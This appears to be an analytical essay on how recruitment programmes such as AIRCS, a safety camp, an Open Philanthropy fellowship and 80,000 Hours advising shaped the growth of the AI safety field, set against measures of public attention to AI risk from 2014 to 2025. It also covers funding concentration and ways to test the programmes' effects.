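Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, tried to explain why Americans had suddenly begun to worry about the environment, and to predict how long they would go on worrying. He argued that public alarm about most domestic problems follows a regular cycle and has little to do with whether the problem is getting worse. The cycle has five stages, which can be long or short:

1. The problem exists and some experts are worried, but the public takes little notice.
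2. The public discovers the problem and becomes both alarmed and confident that society can solve it.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost.
4. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored.
5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals.

Downs added that the organisations people create in the second stage usually survive into the fifth and still have some effect. If AI risk followed this cycle, the publicity of 2014–2015 was the second stage, 2016 to 2021 was the fifth, and the recruitment programmes grew out of organisations that had survived.

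Hogwood and a colleague (1985) compared the theory with the activity of US government bodies and found that activity usually peaked at the same time as public concern or shortly afterwards. Open Philanthropy began making AI grants in 2015, which fits this pattern. AIRCS, the Camp and the Fellowship fit it less well because they all began in 2018.

### Attention to AI risk from 2014 to 2023

The best yearly series comes from *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, in which Shen (2026) counted Wall Street Journal articles containing at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 risk words, such as "danger" or "crisis". The share of such articles was low before 2016 and rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, most sharply after 2022.

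This measure is so broad that an article about a risky investment in an AI company could easily qualify. Shen also sorted the articles into topics and compared these with a standard classification of AI risks. None of the topics matched the category for unsafe or unreliable AI systems, the closest to loss of control.

A narrower count shows a similar pattern. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for English-language articles mentioning both AI and "existential risk". She found more than 2,000 from 2005 to June 2023, with a real increase from about 2017 (or after 2018, according to her graph's caption). Her account of the British press doesn't suggest that the subject disappeared after 2015. Elon Musk was still warning about AI in 2017, a report by 26 experts on malicious uses of AI made the news in 2018, and reviewers discussed Toby Ord's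 book *The Precipice* in 2020.

Search data is less clear. Stewart (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, found that for most of the previous decade people searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs. Americans usually searched for OpenAI less than for Blockbuster Video, which had closed in 2014. Searches for AI alignment rose over the decade and roughly quadrupled between early 2021 and early 2023, but were still only about as common as searches for colonising the moon. Google publishes only relative search volumes, so Stewart could compare subjects but couldn't say how many people had searched for each.

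The publicity of 2014–2015 was also small compared with what came later. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which covers 30 years of the New York Times, reports that both optimistic and pessimistic articles about AI increased steeply from 2009, with optimistic ones two to three times as common. According to The Conversation's *How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, newspaper articles about the apocalypse hardly mentioned AI until after 2015. In 2023, for the first time, more of them mentioned AI than nuclear war.

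Public attention probably rose slowly from a very low level in 2016–2021. Yearly figures for existential risk alone might show a small dip after 2015, but none of these measures suggests a collapse. These years look more like the first stage of Downs's cycle than the fifth, because specialists and a few rich donors were worried while most other people had not yet heard of the problem. The programmes therefore ran while public interest was low, but they didn't have to make up for a loss of interest.

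### Places, year by year

The next table shows the programmes alongside these measures of attention. The advising figures come from several sources, and some count calls while others count people. A reader's comment on *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* gives about 100 calls in 2016 and about 250 in later years. The 2019 and 2020 figures are 80,000 Hours' own, and the 2020 figure was a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) gives the total for 2021, and a later review by 80,000 Hours compares 2022 with 2020.

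| Year | Attention | Advising, all causes | AIRCS places | Camp places | New fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.31% of Wall Street Journal articles | about 100 calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | News on AI and existential risk starts to increase | about 250 calls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2018 | Slow rise | about 250 calls | about 120 | 47 | 7 |
| 2019 | Slow rise | about 200 people | about 120 | 28 | 8 |
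| 2020 | Slow rise | 200–300 people | some, early in the year | 24 | 10 |
| 2021 | Searches for AI alignment climb faster | over 800 calls | 0 | 22 | 5 |
| 2022 | Searches for AI climb steeply | three times as many calls as in 2020 | 0 | 45 | 11 |

Advising was the only one of the four programmes that existed in 2016 and 2017. The other three, AIRCS, the Camp and the Fellowship, offered most of their places in two of the six low-attention years, with about 174 in 2018 and 156 in 2019. In 2021 they offered 27, 84% fewer than in 2018.

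The pandemic caused most of the fall, because it stopped AIRCS, which had provided about three-quarters of the places. The Camp survived by moving online, but its volunteers still had to raise money for each edition separately. Advising was much less exposed to these problems. 80,000 Hours hired two more advisers in 2021 and spoke to about half of its applicants, compared with about a fifth the year before.

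If AIRCS, the Camp and the Fellowship had been the main way into the field, fewer people should have entered in 2021 and 2022. There is no yearly count of new entrants to check this, but interest was not falling. Applications to the Camp rose almost sixfold between the 2021 and 2022 editions, and the new reading course in Cambridge was far more popular than its organisers had expected.

### One funder with few staff

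Open Philanthropy paid for the entire Fellowship and was an important donor to 80,000 Hours and MIRI. Only the Camp ran without its funding. Two of the four programmes could have continued for a while if Open Philanthropy had lost interest, but perhaps not at the same size.

Open Philanthropy had plenty of money but very few people to decide how to spend it. Daniel Dewey handled most of the early AI grants and had left by May 2021. Asya Bergal joined that year and divided her time between technical safety and capacity building, as she recalls in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Ajeya Cotra began making technical grants in November 2022. Almost a year later, in a comment on *There should be more AI safety orgs*, she wrote that she was still the only person there who worked mainly on technical safety grants. She had spent her first few months on applicants who had lost money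 in the collapse of FTX, and had put off inviting open applications because she couldn't have kept up with them.

The shortage affected what happened to people after their training. Cotra explained that Open Philanthropy had a higher standard for paying someone to start an organisation than for paying the same person to do a doctorate or change career. New organisations with young founders often led to complications, and senior staff hadn't had time to settle on a policy. This precaution was reasonable for any single grant, but across the field it made training people easier than employing them.

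Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has since admitted that it was slow to increase its spending on technical safety as AI became more capable. It was glad that a smaller fund had been making its own grants in the meantime. This shows how much depended on the judgement and spare time of a few people, though it doesn't prove that more staff would have meant more safety researchers in 2018.

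### Tracing the founders back

The programmes could have mattered a great deal even with few participants if some of them later built the organisations that trained and employed others in the field. Four organisations that grew between 2021 and 2023 are a good test of this: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, MATS and FAR AI, a research nonprofit that also runs events.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood was closely involved with AIRCS as an organiser, and was already a researcher at MIRI when he recruited for the workshops. He doesn't explain on his website how he got into the field or mention any of the four programmes. Running AIRCS may have taught him how to find and train people. Redwood later held its own machine learning bootcamps, and one current employee told Bergal that talking to Shlegeris at a student retreat had probably got him his job. AIRCS plausibly influenced Redwood, but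 nobody at Redwood says so in these accounts.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was already doing safety research when he became an Open Philanthropy fellow. The fellowship could still have made it easier for him to start an organisation, for example by giving him useful contacts.

MATS began as a side project by full-time students at Stanford. Ryan Kidd, who has run it with Christian Smith since late 2022, was a physics PhD student in Australia. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, applied without success to two research groups and then joined the MATS pilot as a participant. During the pilot, he sent one of the organisers a document on how to improve the programme, and they invited him to join them. Kidd gave Bergal a ranked list of seven influences, which included none of the four programmes. His university's effective altruism group came first, *The Precipice* second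 and a workshop called Icecone third.

Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR AI, studied for his doctorate at Berkeley but wasn't in any of the Fellowship's first four classes, and has no obvious connection with the other programmes. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research attended the Camp, but only in 2022, and didn't mention it when he described what had mattered most.

Of these five people, two took part in one of the programmes, one helped to run one, and two have no clear link to any of them. Only Hendrycks took part before 2022. Including the several co-founders and the students who started MATS, who are left out here, could change the count. As it stands, the count gives little support to the idea that these organisations came out of the four programmes.

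Bergal published nine personal accounts, including Kidd's and Hobbhahn's. Of the nine people, only Neel Nanda credited one of the four programmes, for his call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours. Most had been involved with a university group. Bergal chose the nine and looked for people who had started within the past five years, so AIRCS and the first camps were unlikely to appear.

The accounts are more favourable to small in-person workshops like AIRCS. Four of the nine people described such a workshop from 2022 as a turning point or as the place where they met someone who later mattered to their career. One of them, Max Nadeau, said a workshop had greatly accelerated his career. Someone he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp, where he expected to stay for three days but stayed for six weeks. He went on to an internship at Redwood and then a job at Open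 Philanthropy.

Bergal also thinks that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whereas now they often find it directly. This is the best argument for the programmes, because a conversation with somebody who works on a subject is harder to replace when newspapers and friends aren't talking about it. A workshop in 2018 could therefore have changed a larger share of its participants' careers than the same workshop in 2025, even if its alumni didn't start any well-known organisations.

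The field also helped create the attention AI risk received in 2023. In May of that year, the Center for AI Safety released a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and academics signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nerlich describes it as one of the events that made the subject a major talking point. The Fellowship may deserve a little credit for the statement, to the extent that it helped Hendrycks.

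### Other reasons people came

Companies were hiring, and by 2021 someone like Nanda could intern at DeepMind and then get an offer from Anthropic. He said that once he had settled in there, it was "pretty overdetermined" that he would stay in the field. Companies could have filled their safety research vacancies from the many machine learning graduates. If there are fewer jobs than good applicants, training another applicant mostly changes who gets hired.

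By 2023, a shortage of jobs was a serious problem. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn estimated that between 100 and 500 people worked in the field, and complained that it was turning away engineers with years of experience who understood alignment well. One such commenter had led a team of data scientists, taken the reading course and spent 18 months on independent research, but many organisations had rejected him. The post later led to a job for him. The early programmes had better timing. In 2018, MIRI had money for engineers it had not yet found, so a suitable recruit was more likely to increase the number of people in the field.

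Universities were another route, and in Bergal's 2023 survey more people named a university group than 80,000 Hours. A student could meet friends who cared about AI risk, learn machine learning in ordinary courses and find a supervisor without attending any of the four programmes. Open Philanthropy, the programmes' main funder, also funded some of this university activity, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI and many student groups. If university groups explain most of the growth, the four programmes deserve less credit for it, but Open Philanthropy still deserves some.

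Progress in AI itself drew people into the field before the public noticed it. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model far more fluent than earlier ones, in June 2020. One student in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* had assumed that superintelligence wouldn't arrive in his lifetime, and became steadily more worried as language models improved. Applications to the Camp and the Cambridge course rose after GPT-3 but more than a year before ChatGPT raised public interest. Lockdowns and *The Precipice* may have contributed too. But better language models can't explain much about why people came to AIRCS in early 2018, when the models could barely write a coherent page.

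The most serious alternative explanation for those earlier participants is that they would have entered the field anyway. In its notes on 2018, 80,000 Hours describes Caleb W, a policy adviser in New Zealand who had already decided to work on existential risk when he applied for advice. He thought he would have had less than a 50% chance of ending up on a prestigious security studies course in the United States without 80,000 Hours, but he expected that he would still have been aiming to reduce existential risk. 80,000 Hours also reports how people with substantial career changes recorded in 2018 had first heard of it. Eight of the 22 who answered had heard of it through effective altruism.

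A programme can still be useful to someone who would have entered the field anyway. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have found his way into the field eventually, but that a grant and a fellowship had made him useful much sooner. Bringing someone in two years early mattered more in 2018, when there were few researchers, than it would today.

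All of these explanations can also apply to the same person, who might become interested because of a language model, meet researchers at a workshop and then join a company that was hiring.

### How to tell the explanations apart

MIRI had planned ten AIRCS workshops for 2020 but abruptly ended the programme because of the pandemic, not because of anything participants had done. If MIRI still has the list of people it had invited for that spring, a researcher could compare their careers with those of people who attended in 2019. Both groups would have passed the same selection, so their prior commitment would be similar.

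The comparison would be imperfect because the pandemic changed people's careers in other ways and the groups are small. If, for example, 20% of 120 attendees and 10% of 50 people who missed out later worked on AI safety, the difference of ten percentage points would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance alone could explain it. The study could detect or rule out a very large effect, but it could not detect a modest one.

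Records of vacancies would make it easier to assess the role of company hiring. If AI safety teams had posts they couldn't fill in 2018 and 2019, extra candidates probably made the field larger. If the teams were already rejecting people they would have been happy to employ, the programmes mainly gave them a better choice of candidates.

To measure the effect of language models, a researcher could use application forms to find out when people first became interested, which avoids relying on what they remember years later. A jump in interest soon after GPT-3 in countries with no programme or active student group would suggest that the technology caused it. To measure the effect of student groups, the researcher could compare similar universities whose groups started in different years. Groups tend to start where students are already interested, so the researcher would need to check whether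 interest was rising before the group existed.

### Capacity building in 2025

The early programmes were tiny compared with what came later. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, according to Bergal. That is about 23 times what AI Impacts thought the whole field had spent in 2016. It is also almost 15 times the combined cost of the Fellowship's first four classes, running the Camp's first six editions and everything 80,000 Hours did up to the end of 2018. (The cost of AIRCS is unknown, and some of the $150 million went to work on other risks.)

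The team had 11 staff, about a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. Each was responsible for an average of about $14 million a year, twice the cost of the Fellowship's first four classes.

Money and attention rose together, much as Hogwood would have predicted. Between 2016 and 2025, the share of Wall Street Journal articles that mentioned AI and risk grew about 25-fold. The results of today's programmes are therefore a poor guide to what the earlier ones achieved, because a newcomer in 2025 could read about AI risk in a newspaper and choose from dozens of courses and fellowships.

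The field still depends heavily on the same funder, Coefficient Giving. The largest recipients of the team's grants include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours and FAR AI's events, so a change in the funder's policy could affect all of them at once. One commenter on Bergal's post expected Anthropic employees to become major donors very soon. That would reduce the field's reliance on a single foundation, but its funding would then depend more on how well an AI company does.
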